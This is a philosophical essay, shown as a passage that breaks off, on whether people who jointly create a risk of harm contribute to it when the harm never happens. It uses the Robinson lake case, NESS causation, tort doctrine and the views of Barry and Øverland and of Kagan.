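# Contributing to the Imposition of Risk as Distinct from Contributing to the Eventual Harm

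## Many contributors and a harm that may never happen

The hardest cases of contribution to harm are those in which many people's acts together cause a harm that no single act was needed to produce. Philosophers and lawyers have developed ways to explain how each person contributed, but designed them for harms that had already happened, such as a burnt house or a drowned man. When people's acts together make a disaster more likely, but the disaster may never happen, it is not obvious whether each person has contributed to the harm, to the risk of it, or to nothing. The question arises for AI researchers because many people are building systems that some of them fear could cause a catastrophe, which has not happened and may never happen.

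### Robinson and the fifty-one shovellers

In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland describe a man named Robinson who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel waste from their gardens into the water. The lake rises and submerges the island, and Robinson drowns. One of the fifty-one is Tom, who is digging for valuables and wants to get rid of the soil. His load alone would not have harmed Robinson.

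The story has three versions. In the first, the flood happens only if every load is dumped, so Robinson would have lived if Tom had kept his waste at home. Tom's act is then a *difference-maker*, an act without which the outcome, or its probability, would have been different. In the second, fifty loads or fewer are enough, and Robinson drowns whether or not Tom joins in. His death is then an *overdetermined outcome*, one that would have happened even if any one of the contributing acts had been missing. In the third, Tom dumps his waste after Robinson is dead, and Barry and Øverland find it hard to see what reason Tom would then have to hold back.

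The overdetermined version is the awkward one. Tom can truthfully say that Robinson would still have died if Tom had not taken part, and each of the other fifty can say the same of themselves. If we accept all fifty-one excuses, then nobody drowned Robinson, even though he would be alive if none of them had taken part.

Some people accept this. Barry and Øverland cite the philosopher Frank Jackson, who holds that the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes. They do not claim to refute him, but they raise a difficulty. Suppose somebody could still rescue Robinson, but only in a way that placed a heavy burden on each shoveller. It seems permissible to make the shovellers bear much more of that burden than an innocent passer-by. This is hard to explain if Tom has no more of a duty towards Robinson than the passer-by has.

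Barry and Øverland are mainly concerned with climate change, where it is often unclear which version of the case applies. They discuss an estimate by John Nolt, who divided the expected harm from American emissions by the number of Americans and concluded that the average American is responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. This figure is an average share of the harm, and those two people might suffer or die even without any one American's emissions. John Broome thinks that the 800 tonnes of greenhouse gas an adult in a rich country emits over a lifetime very probably do make a difference to somebody. Even if he is right, the same person's emissions will make no difference to many other harms.

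### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have the same trouble, and courts have to resolve it to decide who pays. Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened *but for* that conduct. Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that this test fails when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and destroy it. Neither fire was needed, given the other, so the test implies the absurd conclusion that neither burned down the house.

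One popular repair is to describe the injury in more detail. Both fires were needed for the house to burn down at the exact minute it did and leave the exact pattern of debris it left. Wright and Puppe reply that this method can make anything a cause. If the victim of an accident was wearing a hat, including the hat in the description of the injury makes the hat necessary too.

Richard Wright and Ingeborg Puppe prefer a different approach, which goes back to John Stuart Mill. In 1843 Mill argued that an effect rarely if ever follows from one condition alone. It follows from a set of conditions that are sufficient together, each of which is needed to make the set sufficient. In their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré used this idea to identify causes in particular cases: a condition is a cause if it completes a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient. J.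 L. Mackie followed in 1965 with the *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Mackie often gets credit for the whole idea, which Wright and Puppe think is a mistake. He used it to analyse general causal laws, but still insisted that a particular effect would not have happened without its cause. Puppe reached the sufficient-set test by another route in Germany in 1980, and Wright gave it its current name in 1985.

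An act is a *NESS condition* of an outcome if it was a Necessary Element of some Set of actual, earlier conditions that was Sufficient for that outcome. More broadly, a *sufficient-set account* is any account on which an act contributes to an outcome by being a necessary part of a set of actual conditions sufficient to produce it.

Robinson's case shows how the test works. Suppose it takes forty loads to flood the island, given the shape of the lake and the height of the island. Tom's load and any thirty-nine of the others are then sufficient together, but without Tom's load the remaining thirty-nine are too few. His load was therefore necessary to the sufficiency of that set, so he is a NESS condition of the drowning. The other eleven loads also went into the lake, but they are not members of this particular set. The same reasoning applies to the woman next door and to every one of the fifty-one.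 Tom's thirty-nine partners can be chosen from the other fifty in more than 37 billion ways, and the test requires only one such set.

Wright and Puppe give a simpler example. Three people vote for a motion that needs two votes. No single vote is necessary or sufficient for the motion to pass. But any two votes are sufficient, and each vote is necessary for some pair to be sufficient, so all three voters help to pass the motion.

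This doesn't make everyone a contributor, because a contributor must be necessary to a set that is sufficient for the flood. If we add a man whistling on the shore to the forty loads, the enlarged set is still sufficient, but the forty loads are sufficient without him. He is therefore not necessary to that set, or to any other sufficient set.

Barry and Øverland agree that all fifty-one shovellers pass the NESS test, but they don't think passing it amounts to contributing. In their counterexample, Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a shop window. Bill's rock smashes the glass, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later without touching anything. They say Ben's throw is a NESS condition of the breakage, yet Ben clearly did not help to break the window.

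This seems to be an objection to a loose version of the test. Wright and Puppe require every condition in the set to have been present, including intermediate ones. A second fire that arrives after the house has burned down completes no sufficient set, because the set includes a house still standing when the fire arrives. Ben's rock likewise has no intact window to hit. The point still affects how many shovellers count as contributors to the death. If they come one after another and the fortieth load drowns Robinson, the last eleven contributed nothing to his death. All fifty-one count only if all the waste is in the lake before the water reaches him, so I assume from here on that it is.

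Wright and Puppe also disagree with each other about people who do a little alongside others who do a lot. Suppose a building firm tips forty loads, which is enough by itself, and Tom is the only other person to tip anything. Wright would still count Tom's load as a cause. He would say that the firm tipped *at least* thirty-nine loads, and that Tom's load completes a sufficient set when the firm's contribution is described that way. Puppe rejects this reasoning. On her version, an act that was insufficient by itself is not a cause when another act was sufficient by itself. The verdict that everyone contributed is therefore safest where the contributions are of similar size.

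### The island that may stay dry

In a variant of the case, the fifty-one tip their waste in the autumn, and the lake stops rising just short of Robinson's door. Only a violent winter storm would make it flood the island. Forty loads are again the minimum needed for a storm to do this, and the chance of such a storm before the lake drains in spring is one in ten.

If the storm comes, the case raises little that is new. Robinson drowns, the storm and any forty loads form a sufficient set, and each of the fifty-one loads is a NESS condition of his death.

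If the storm never comes, nobody drowns. No set of actual conditions was sufficient for a drowning, so Tom's load cannot have been a necessary part of such a set, and neither he nor anyone else passes the test. Yet Tom acts in exactly the same way whether or not the storm comes, for the same reasons and knowing the same facts. In January, it is impossible to say whether the storm will come.

One could say that Tom contributed nothing in the dry winter, because nothing happened. Robinson may well feel that something did happen if he learns in April what was going on. But he is dry and healthy, and may have slept soundly all winter, so any complaint he has would seem to be about the risk.

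The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can also be the probability of the event, or that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. Finally, decision theorists describe a choice as made "under risk" when the probabilities are known. Here, *risk* means the probability of a harm. *Risk imposition* is acting in a way that exposes someone else to such a probability, and a *pure risk* is an imposed risk that never results in the harm.

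The purest example comes from Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper feels no pain or fear. Smith takes it that the gunman still violated the sleeper's rights, and that a bystander could permissibly have used force, even extreme force, to stop him. Philosophers disagree about whether the gunman also harmed the sleeper, but hardly anyone would say he did nothing to the sleeper.

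Smith also separates the risk a person imposes from the risk that was there anyway. Anyone might die in a house fire, but a neighbour who makes toast imposes only the tiny risk of a fire that results from the toast. If Robinson's lake sometimes floods by itself, that background danger is nobody's doing, and the shovellers are responsible at most for floods that would involve their waste. The one in ten above is the risk of a flood of that kind.

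The dry winter resembles the revolver case, except that it involves fifty-one people instead of a single gunman. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defines risking a harm as increasing its likelihood, and she includes risks that several agents impose. The fifty-one together increase the likelihood, because their waste raises the chance of a storm flooding the island in this way from zero to one in ten. But without Tom's load, the other fifty loads would still be enough for the storm to flood the island, and the chance would still be one in ten. Tom individually has not increased the likelihood, so the risk is overdetermined, as the drowning was.

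### Three kinds of probability

"One in ten" could also refer to different kinds of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three. *Objective chance* is a feature of the world, whatever anyone knows, such as the probability that a radium atom will decay within 10,000 years. *Evidence-relative probability* is the probability that a given body of evidence supports, as when geological data make an earthquake in California likely this decade. A *degree of belief* is how confident a particular person is.

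The three probabilities can differ for a walker who meets a grass snake. Grass snakes have no poison, so the objective chance that this one will poison her is zero. She knows only that it is a snake, that some local snakes are poisonous and that she can't tell them apart. On that evidence, a probability of one in twenty might be reasonable. But she has been terrified of snakes since childhood and is nine-tenths sure that a bite would poison her. The Stanford entry on risk uses the same animal to show how people ordinarily talk. They would say that someone who doesn't know whether the snake is poisonous is *uncertain*, but that there is no *risk* of poisoning, because the snake has no poison.

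The same split can arise in the case of Robinson's lake. Suppose that an old drain, which everyone has forgotten, would have carried off the water in any storm. The objective chance of a flood was then zero, but the best evidence available in January still supported one in ten, and Tom never considered the possibility. The shovellers imposed a risk on Robinson if the probability that counts is the one supported by the evidence, but not if it is objective chance. A person's own degree of belief seems the worst of the three measures of what he has done to others, since Tom could then make Robinson safer by being more careless about the facts.

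Objective chance has its own difficulties. If the state of the atmosphere in January settled whether a storm was coming, then the chance in January was either zero or one, and in every dry winter it was zero. There would then be no pure risks of this kind. Even if the chances lie somewhere in between, people seldom know them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, probabilities are strictly known mostly in textbook cases involving dice and coins, while a unique complex system such as the climate has important aspects that nobody can predict. For a disaster without precedent, people may be able to discuss only the probability that the evidence supports.

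### Three things to answer for

There are, then, three different things for which somebody might call Tom to account:

1. helping to cause a harm;
2. running a chance of helping to cause it;
3. helping to create the chance of it.

Running a chance of helping to cause a drowning is different from helping to create the chance of a drowning, though the two are easy to confuse. In the first case, it is uncertain whether Tom will contribute to a death. But if he helps to create the chance, he contributes to Robinson's danger, and Robinson is in danger in January whatever the weather does later.

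Two cases from Barry and Øverland illustrate the distinction. In one, a man points a revolver with fifty-one chambers and one bullet at somebody and pulls the trigger. In the other, fifty-one people shoot at one victim, when a single shot is enough to kill, and each has a one in fifty-one chance of being the killer. The man with the revolver and each member of the crowd have the same chance of causing a death. But the revolver's victim is in danger only because of that one man, whereas the crowd's victim will die whether or not any given member fires. Barry and Øverland think this difference is morally significant, because only the man with the revolver might affect whether somebody dies. They still hold that each member of the crowd has a reason not to shoot, because he might become part of what actually kills the victim.

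The three descriptions give different results in Robinson's dry winter. Nobody helped to cause a drowning. All fifty-one had a chance of helping to cause one, and that chance ended in the spring. If they also created a danger, it remains true afterwards that they created it. Tom will say again that fifty loads would have made the danger just as great. When he said this about the drowning, the answer was that his load belonged to a set of forty that was enough to cause a flood. To give him the same answer about the danger, one has to show that a set of acts can be sufficient for a *probability*, as forty loads can be sufficient for a flood.

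## The view that no one contributes until the harm occurs

There may be no need to show any such thing. Nobody passes the NESS test in the dry winter, and one can simply accept that verdict. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. If a set of actual conditions had been sufficient for Robinson's drowning, he would have drowned.
2. He did not drown, so no such set existed.
3. Contributing to his drowning requires a place in such a set, so nobody contributed to it.

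The argument depends mainly on step 1, which is true by definition. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) conclude that "sufficient" in the NESS test must mean *lawfully sufficient*. A set of conditions is lawfully sufficient for an outcome if the conditions and the laws of nature together entail it. So if an outcome did not occur, every set that would have been sufficient for it lacked at least one condition. In Robinson's case, the missing condition was the storm.

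Wright and Puppe apply similar reasoning to a death that did happen. A woman drinks a poison that has no antidote and will kill her within hours. Before it does, somebody cuts off her head with an axe. They conclude that the poison did not contribute to her death, because the poisoning never ran its full course. If that is right, Tom's load can hardly have contributed to a death, since the person it put at risk is still alive.

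This conclusion rules out contributions to the drowning but not to the one-in-ten chance of it, which the three steps don't cover. To conclude that Tom contributed to nothing, one must also hold that a chance of drowning is not itself an outcome.

### Careless acts that come to nothing

The case for that extra premise starts from the idea that contribution is a matter of history, so asking who contributed to a fire is asking how the fire came about. Wright and Puppe quote Leon Green, who complained in 1962 that the but-for test takes "the eye off the ball", because it directs attention to what would have happened if things had been different. The same complaint applies to probabilities. Wright (2007), in *Loss of chance*, an email discussion among lawyers, compares prior probabilities to betting odds, which help a person decide how to bet on a race but give no information about which horse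 won.

Wright (2011), in *Proving Causation*, makes the point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. The probability that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1 per cent. On one common reading of the civil standard of proof, that is enough to make all thousand liable, including the 499 who paid. Wright thinks no court would hold any of them liable, even if only fifty had paid. The figure describes the crowd and gives no information about what any one spectator did. A defender of the view can likewise treat "one in ten" as describing winters of this kind rather than anything that happened to Robinson in this one.

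This argument is persuasive about harms that have already occurred. If somebody wants to know in April whether Tom helped to drown Robinson, the odds in January are irrelevant. But in January Robinson wants to know how likely he is to drown and who made it so likely, and the odds are a direct answer to the first question. Wright's examples show that a probability is poor evidence that a particular person caused a harm, but they don't show that people cannot bring about a probability.

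The defender's better point is that the view doesn't require us to go easy on Tom. Jotwell (2013), an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's example of a drunk driver who gets home safely. Oberdiek thinks it makes sense to say that she did something wrong, and that a person she almost hit could truthfully tell her so. A defender of the view can agree. How she drove and what she knew made her careless, whether or not she hit anyone. Tom was careless in the autumn in the same sense, and we can hold that against him without saying that he produced a portion of the danger.

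Tort law, under which victims sue people who have wronged them, seems to fit this view. In *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, Wright (2003) says that no defendant is liable in tort, however risky or blameworthy the conduct, "unless and until" it has caused harm to a particular person or that person's property. He argues, following Kant, that the law protects each person's freedom to act in the world, consistently with everyone else's, so tort law has nothing to put right until somebody has set that freedom back. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) likewise hold that a plaintiff must establish a *realized* wrong, and that a heightened risk is not enough under existing negligence law.

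Another review in Jotwell reports an objection to making harm a requirement. If carelessness towards others is wrongful in itself, then harm is inessential to a legal claim. If it isn't, then it is unclear what makes the resulting harm wrongful. This objection seems hasty, because a legal wrong could consist of carelessness and harm together, just as a killing requires both an act and a death.

Criminal law is harder for this view to explain, since it punishes attempts that hurt nobody. Wright answers that criminals harm the security of every member of society by disregarding the rules of social order. That is plausible for a failed bombing that makes the news. But if nobody saw a drunk driver, saying that he harmed everyone's security looks like inventing an effect, and the view was attractive because it didn't require this.

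### If the harm itself depends on chance

The argument so far assumes that when a harm occurs, some set of conditions guaranteed it. If some events happen partly by chance, this may be false. The NESS test could then fail to find any contributors even to harms that have happened.

Fumerton and Kress give an example in which Jones plants a bomb in somebody's house. The decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years will trigger the bomb, and they suppose that the timing of the decay is pure chance. The element decays after five minutes and the bomb destroys the house. Nothing beforehand guaranteed this or even made it likely. They conclude that planting the bomb was not a NESS condition of the destruction, though Jones obviously caused it.

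The but-for test gives the right answer here, because the house would have survived if Jones had stayed away. Fumerton and Kress argue, however, that requiring an act to pass at least one of the two tests would still exclude some contributions. They add a neighbour with an ordinary bomb, which would have gone off ten minutes later if the first had not exploded. Jones's act now passes neither test, and they think it would be absurd to say that he had nothing to do with the destruction.

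A defender of the NESS test can reply that the decay is one of the actual conditions. The decay, the bomb and the standing house were together sufficient for the destruction, and they would not have been sufficient without the bomb. Jones put the bomb there, so he contributed. The neighbour's bomb makes no difference, because by the time it would have gone off there was no house left to destroy. The same reply works for Robinson's lake, even if the winter storm comes by pure chance.

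The reply fails, though, when people's acts affect the chance event itself. Suppose the fifty-one burn their waste instead of tipping it into the lake. A storm big enough to flood the island by itself had a one in a hundred chance of occurring, and their smoke raises that chance to one in ten. The storm comes, and Robinson drowns. If the weather is truly a matter of chance, no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the storm, even with the smoke. And once the storm had arrived, it was sufficient for the flood without the smoke. So the smoke is not a necessary part of any sufficient set, and nobody who burned waste contributed to the death, even though the smoke made the storm ten times as likely.

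One response is to deny that the weather is a matter of chance. Wright and Puppe follow Mill in treating causal laws as invariable. On their account, people mostly work with rough generalisations that hold only some of the time, but to claim that one thing caused another is to claim that the exceptionless laws underlying those generalisations applied in full. "Smoke makes storms more likely" would be one of the rough generalisations, and the exact state of the air would determine whether a storm was coming. This also suits the view that no one contributes until the harm occurs, because in a dry winter there would have been no objective chance of a flood for anyone to help create.

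The analysis of contribution now depends on a claim about physics, which is a problem. Fumerton and Kress point out that people can conclude that a knife through the heart contributed to a death without first being convinced of determinism.

The other solution is to amend the test so that an act would contribute to a harm if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions sufficient for some *probability* of the harm, and the harm then occurred. If forty fires make enough smoke to raise the chance of drowning to one in ten, each of the fifty-one passes this test when Robinson drowns.

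But a defender who accepts this amendment concedes about half of the rival view. Under the original test, there was no sufficient set if there was no harm, and the view followed. Under the amended test, there is a sufficient set even in a dry winter, because whatever was enough for a one-in-ten chance was enough for it whether or not the storm came. Only the clause "and the harm then occurred" now prevents anyone from counting as a contributor in a dry winter. The defender can keep that clause, since it is odd to speak of contributing to a harm that doesn't exist. But the defender can no longer deny that a set of acts can be sufficient for a probability, which is what was missing from the answer to Tom. It remains open whether a chance of harm is an outcome in its own right, and whether anyone should care who contributed to it.

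The view also counts too many people as contributors. *Proving Causation* discusses hunters who fire in someone's direction when only one pellet hits. Suppose there are two hunters, and where their pellets go is a matter of chance. Each shot was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for some probability of injury, and an injury occurred. Both hunters would therefore count as contributing to the injury, although one missed.

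To exclude the hunter who missed, one has to require that the process he started actually reached the victim. Wright's *Once More Into the Bramble Bush* develops a notion of *causal* sufficiency that might do this, since it is supposed to involve more than what follows from the facts. Fumerton and Kress think it makes his account circular. They discuss a ship that cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the river, and another bridge has collapsed further upstream. Wright says that the upstream bridge did not cause the delay, since the ship never got that far. But the upstream blockage and the ship's position below it are lawfully sufficient for the ship not to arrive. Wright can exclude the upstream bridge by appealing to causal sufficiency, but then he is using causation to explain causation.

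This circularity does not undermine the argument about the dry winter, because Robinson would have drowned if the actual conditions had been sufficient in either sense.

### Wright's new legal injury

Richard Wright, who named the NESS test, once went further towards recognising risk than his later work suggests. *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes* (Wright 1988) defended joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. According to its subtitle, the defence covered both "Actual Harm and Risk Exposure". Wright also argued in the *Iowa Law Review* that year that some exposures to risk should count as a new legal injury.

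The proposal addressed cases in which nobody can prove what caused a harm. Suppose a patient has a 40 per cent chance of recovery, a doctor's careless mistake cuts it to 10 per cent, and the patient dies. He would probably have died anyway, so his family cannot prove that the mistake killed him, and under the traditional rules they get nothing. If the exposure to extra risk is itself the injury, the family can prove causation, because the doctor's mistake clearly created that risk. Many courts reach a similar result through the doctrine of loss of chance, which gives the family part of the damages. The idea still attracts supporters, including Pressman (2026), who proposes in *Probabilistic Tort Law* to extend partial damages to all torts.

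However, Wright (2007) told the other lawyers in an earlier message in *Loss of chance* that he had rejected his argument since 1990. He had come to see liability in all these cases as an application of "second-best causation doctrines", which are rules for doing rough justice when nobody can prove what caused an injury. For example, courts hold each of the hunters liable unless he can show that his shot was not the one that hit. In other cases, a court might make the defendant pay damages in proportion to the probability that he caused the injury. Under both rules, the injury is still the wound or the death, and the court admits that nobody has proved who caused it.

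The message does not explain what changed Wright's mind. But *Proving Causation*, which reuses material from his articles of 1988 and 2008, contains objections that apply to his old proposal. The main one is that courts that claim to compensate people for a lost chance are really compensating them for something else. If the lost chance were the injury, a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 40 to 10 per cent but who then recovered would also have a claim, since he lost as much chance as the patient who died, but in practice he gets nothing. When the patient dies, courts generally multiply the damages for the death by the lost chance instead of valuing the chance itself. Wright adds that the percentages come from groups of patients, while an individual patient's prospects depend on his genes and other particulars.

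*Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* adds another objection to redefining the injury. If exposure counts as an injury, a careless person might be liable to everyone he puts at risk, including those who are never harmed. The article instead favours an exception to the ordinary rules for proving causation. But someone who already thinks the shovellers did something to Robinson in the dry winter might welcome this wider liability.

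Even in 1988, Wright's proposal covered only "risk exposure that possibly caused the subsequent injury", so it required a subsequent injury. Under this rule, the fifty-one would have been liable for exposing Robinson to the flood only if he drowned. That is awkward, because the weather in February would determine whether his exposure in January had been an injury. One can remove the awkwardness by dropping either the requirement of a later injury or the idea that exposure is an injury, and Wright dropped the second.

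Wright's change of mind supports the view less than it might seem to. He was thinking about people who had suffered harm and could not prove what caused it. The dry winter raises no such problem of proof, so the second-best rules do not help Robinson. Wright and Puppe say that courts never impose liability when causation is clearly lacking, unless letting the defendant off would distort a second-best scheme. Wright concluded that exposure was the wrong basis for compensating people who had been hurt, but he did not have to decide whether people contribute to a danger that passes without harm.

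### Two lakes in January

Suppose there is a second lake, with its own island and fifty-one shovellers, one of whom, Tim, tips in the same load as Tom, for the same reasons and on the same evidence. Each island has a one-in-ten chance of flooding. A storm floods Tim's island, killing an islander, but misses Tom's lake. If contribution requires an actual harm, Tim contributed to a death and Tom contributed to nothing, though neither man had any control over the difference. A defender of this view can accept that result, because only one islander died and it isn't obvious that Tim and Tom should count as having done the same thing. They were equally careless, but whether they are equally to blame is a separate question about luck.

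It is harder to accept that no one can say anything useful in January. If the future is fixed, Tim's load will be part of what kills someone and Tom's will not, but nobody can know this. If the future is open, there is no fact to know yet.

Yet people may need an answer in January. Suppose someone could drain both lakes at some expense, and we must decide who should pay. It seems fair to charge the shovellers before an innocent passer-by, just as Barry and Øverland thought it fair to make them bear more of the burden of a rescue. The natural explanation is that the shovellers helped to make the lakes dangerous, but a defender of the view cannot give that explanation.

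The defender could say instead that they should pay because they were careless. But another man might tip his waste into a ditch that he believes, on good evidence, drains into Tom's lake, when it actually drains into a bog. He would be as careless as Tom, so on this explanation he should pay as much as Tom, even though he had nothing to do with the danger.

Wright's own theory of tort law already recognises a relation between a person and a harm that has not happened. In *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, he allows courts to order people to stop when harm is imminent, and he counts "currently threatening" harm, as well as causing it, as a ground for liability. When a lone gunman takes aim, it is clear enough who is threatening whom. But each of the fifty-one can offer Tom's excuse, and answering it requires an account of how a person can contribute to a threat.

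## The view that what counts is the chance of becoming part of the cause

Tom may have a reason to keep his waste at home even if nobody can contribute to a threat. When he tips in his load, he may be about to help drown Robinson, and that possibility might be reason enough. Barry and Øverland base their theory on this idea. They want to explain what is wrong with joining in a harmful activity when plenty of other people will join in anyway, and their explanation depends on what a person's act might lead to rather than on what it did lead to. In their cases the harm is certain to happen, but the idea needs little change to cover a harm that may not happen.

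### Bill, Ben and the actual set

The theory starts from Bill and Ben, the two rock throwers whose case led Barry and Øverland to reject the NESS test. The case shows what they think contribution consists of, even if a stricter version of the test can handle Ben, whose rock touched nothing. They settle who contributed by looking closely at a film of the incident, taken by a woman called Alice. In a second version of the story, the film shows both rocks hitting the glass, which shatters a little differently from how it would have under either rock alone, so Bill and Ben both contributed.

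Barry and Øverland suspect that lawyers like the NESS test partly for fear that people such as Ben would otherwise pay nothing. Barry and Øverland would rather say that Ben did not contribute, and then ask whether he should pay anyway.

Barry and Øverland analyse the lake case in the same way. If forty loads are enough to drown Robinson and fifty-one people add theirs one after another, only the first forty people killed him. If all the loads go in at the same moment and from the same distance, all fifty-one people killed him, but only 40/51 of each load, or about 78 per cent, contributed to the drowning. They call the conditions that actually produced the drowning the *actual set*.

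This identifies who killed Robinson, but too late to guide Tom. Learning after Robinson's death that Tom's load was the forty-third would not explain why he should or shouldn't have tipped it in. So they propose that the strength of the reason against acting depends on how bad the outcome is and how probable it is that the act will belong to the actual set. How much we should blame Tom overall also depends on what he would have had to give up to refrain, how much he knew and whom else his digging benefited. If his act has no chance of belonging to the actual set, he doesn't have this reason to refrain, though he may have others.

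Suppose it takes forty loads to flood the island, the loads go in one at a time, and Tom has no idea of his place in the queue. If there are forty shovellers, he is certain to be part of the cause. If there are forty-one, his chance is 40/41, and if there are fifty-one, it is 40/51. With fifty-one shovellers and a lower island, his chance is 1/51 if one load would flood it, 2/51 if it takes two, and so on up to certainty if it takes all fifty-one. On this view, Tom's reason not to shovel gets weaker as more people join in and stronger as the flood requires more loads.

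The fraction 40/51 has now appeared with two meanings. When everyone tips at once, Tom is certain to be one of the killers, and 40/51 is the share of his load that does the damage. When they tip in turn, 40/51 is his chance of being one of the killers.

### Adding the chance that nothing happens

Barry and Øverland's wording already allows for an uncertain harm, because an act can belong to the set that brings about a drowning only if there is a drowning. The probability that matters is therefore a product:

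P(Tom helps to drown Robinson) = P(Robinson drowns) × P(Tom's load is in the actual set, if Robinson drowns)

Both probabilities on the right assume that Tom tips in his load.

Suppose the shovelling takes place on a dark morning after rain in the hills, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the lake is already so full that the fortieth load will drown Robinson. Otherwise even fifty-one loads are harmless. Tom's chance of helping to drown him is 1/10 × 40/51, or just under 8 per cent. In the winter-storm case his chance is slightly higher, at one in ten. All the waste is in the lake before any storm arrives, so if the island floods, every load will be part of the flood, and the second probability is one rather than 40/51.

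This view explains some of what the previous one could not. In the autumn, Tom has a reason not to tip in his load, and Tim, at the second lake, has an equally strong one. Tim becomes a killer because of the later storm and Tom does not, but that doesn't change the reason either man had. The view also explains why the shovellers should pay to drain a dangerous lake before a passer-by does, since they risked killing someone and the passer-by did not.

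The man who tips his waste into a ditch, wrongly believing that it drains into the lake, is still a problem for this view. On the evidence, he was as likely as Tom to help drown Robinson, so if evidence-relative probability is what counts, he ought to pay as much as Tom. Their objective chances differ, because the man's waste went into a bog, where it couldn't help to drown anybody. But if the winter's weather was already settled in the autumn, and the winter was dry, Tom's objective chance was also zero.

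On this account, we can say in April, after a dry winter, only that Tom took a chance of contributing to a death and did not contribute to one. When nobody can tell whose acts were in the actual set, Barry and Øverland would have everyone who took such a chance share the cost of compensation, but compensation requires a victim. They give no reason to think that Tom contributed to anything in a winter when nobody was harmed.

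### The same chance with and without a difference

Barry and Øverland themselves hold that a chance of being among the killers is less serious than an equal chance of making somebody die. In their examples, a man with a fifty-one-chamber revolver and each member of a crowd of shooters have the same 1/51 chance of killing, but only the man with the revolver can affect whether anyone dies.

The *joint risk* is the total probability of a harm that several people's acts produce together. One person's *marginal risk* is how much the joint risk would fall if that person stopped while the others carried on.

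| Case | Victim's risk of death | Person's chance of being part of the cause | Person's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone gunman with the revolver | 1/51 | 1/51 | 1/51 |
| One of fifty-one shooters, when one shot is enough | Certain | 1/51 | 0 |
| One of fifty-one shovellers tipping in turn, when forty loads are enough | Certain | 40/51 | 0 |
| Tom before a possible winter storm | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 |

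The lone gunman has a chance of contributing to a death, and he also contributes to the risk of one, since he creates all of that risk. For everyone else in the table, having a chance of being part of the cause does not settle whether they contribute anything to the victim's danger.

These chances can't be shares of Robinson's danger, because they don't add up to it. When the shovellers tip in turn, fifty-one chances of 40/51 add up to forty, which is the number of people who will have killed him, not a probability. If 400 people queue up instead of fifty-one, each person's chance of being in the actual set also falls from 78 per cent to 10 per cent, although Robinson is as certain to drown as before. On this view, Tom could weaken his own reason for staying at home by inviting his friends along, without making Robinson any safer.

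None of this refutes the proposal. Barry and Øverland set out to measure how likely Tom is to become one of the people who killed Robinson. The numbers do measure that, but we can't tell from them who made Robinson's winter dangerous.

### Kagan's chance of making the difference

A more familiar argument uses a different probability, the chance that a person's act will make a difference to the outcome. Kagan (2011) offers it in *Do I Make a Difference?* on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and so seem unable to object to an act that changes nothing. His main example is a butcher who orders twenty-five more chickens each time he sells twenty-five. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens suffer. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a one-in-twenty-five chance of triggering an order for twenty-five more, so the expected harm of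 buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

Kagan then adds, as a correction, that it doesn't matter whether somebody is the twenty-fifth in line. If exactly fifty people buy a chicken, any of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If sixty-seven do, none of them could have prevented it alone, including the person whose purchase set it off.

On Robinson's lake, Tom's load makes a difference only if exactly thirty-nine others tip theirs. If Tom thinks the number of others who do so is equally likely to be anything from zero to fifty, he has a 1/51 chance of making a difference. In the storm case, that means a 1/51 chance of raising Robinson's risk of drowning from zero to one in ten, which adds 1/510 to Robinson's expected risk. So Kagan's argument is about contributing to risk. It applies whether or not the storm comes, because it depends on what Tom could expect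 in the autumn.

But once Tom knows that fifty others are dumping their waste too, there is no chance that his will make the difference. Kagan accepts that consequentialists then have no objection, unless the act has other effects, such as encouraging other people. Barry and Øverland can still object, which is the main advantage of their proposal. They add that the chance Kagan relies on may be tiny even when people don't know how many others are contributing. A butcher who wants to stay in business keeps his orders close to his sales, but nothing keeps the world's emissions close to the level at which one more journey would matter.

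### Three objections

A reply to a later version of the proposal, *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), also aims to show that Tom does something wrong but doubts that causation explains why.

Its first objection is that the proposal covers too few cases. Suppose Kagan's sixty-seven customers know the total and their own places in the queue. The last seventeen then know that their purchases will not be part of the cause of any order, so the proposal gives them no reason to refrain. If there are only twenty-four customers, it gives none of them a reason. Yet to the article's author, there always seems to be something to be said against buying factory-farmed meat or voting for an evil politician.

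Barry and Øverland can reasonably accept this result. They already say that Tom has no such reason if Robinson is dead before Tom picks up his shovel, and they allow for other kinds of reasons. The limitation matters even less when a harm is uncertain, because people seldom know then that they will not be part of the cause. Someone who knew that the winter would be dry would have no reason of this kind to worry about Robinson, and that seems right.

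The second objection is that other considerations will too easily outweigh the reason not to act. A small chance of becoming part of the cause carries little weight, while the benefits of acting may be large. Multiplying that chance by the chance that the harm happens at all weakens the reason further.

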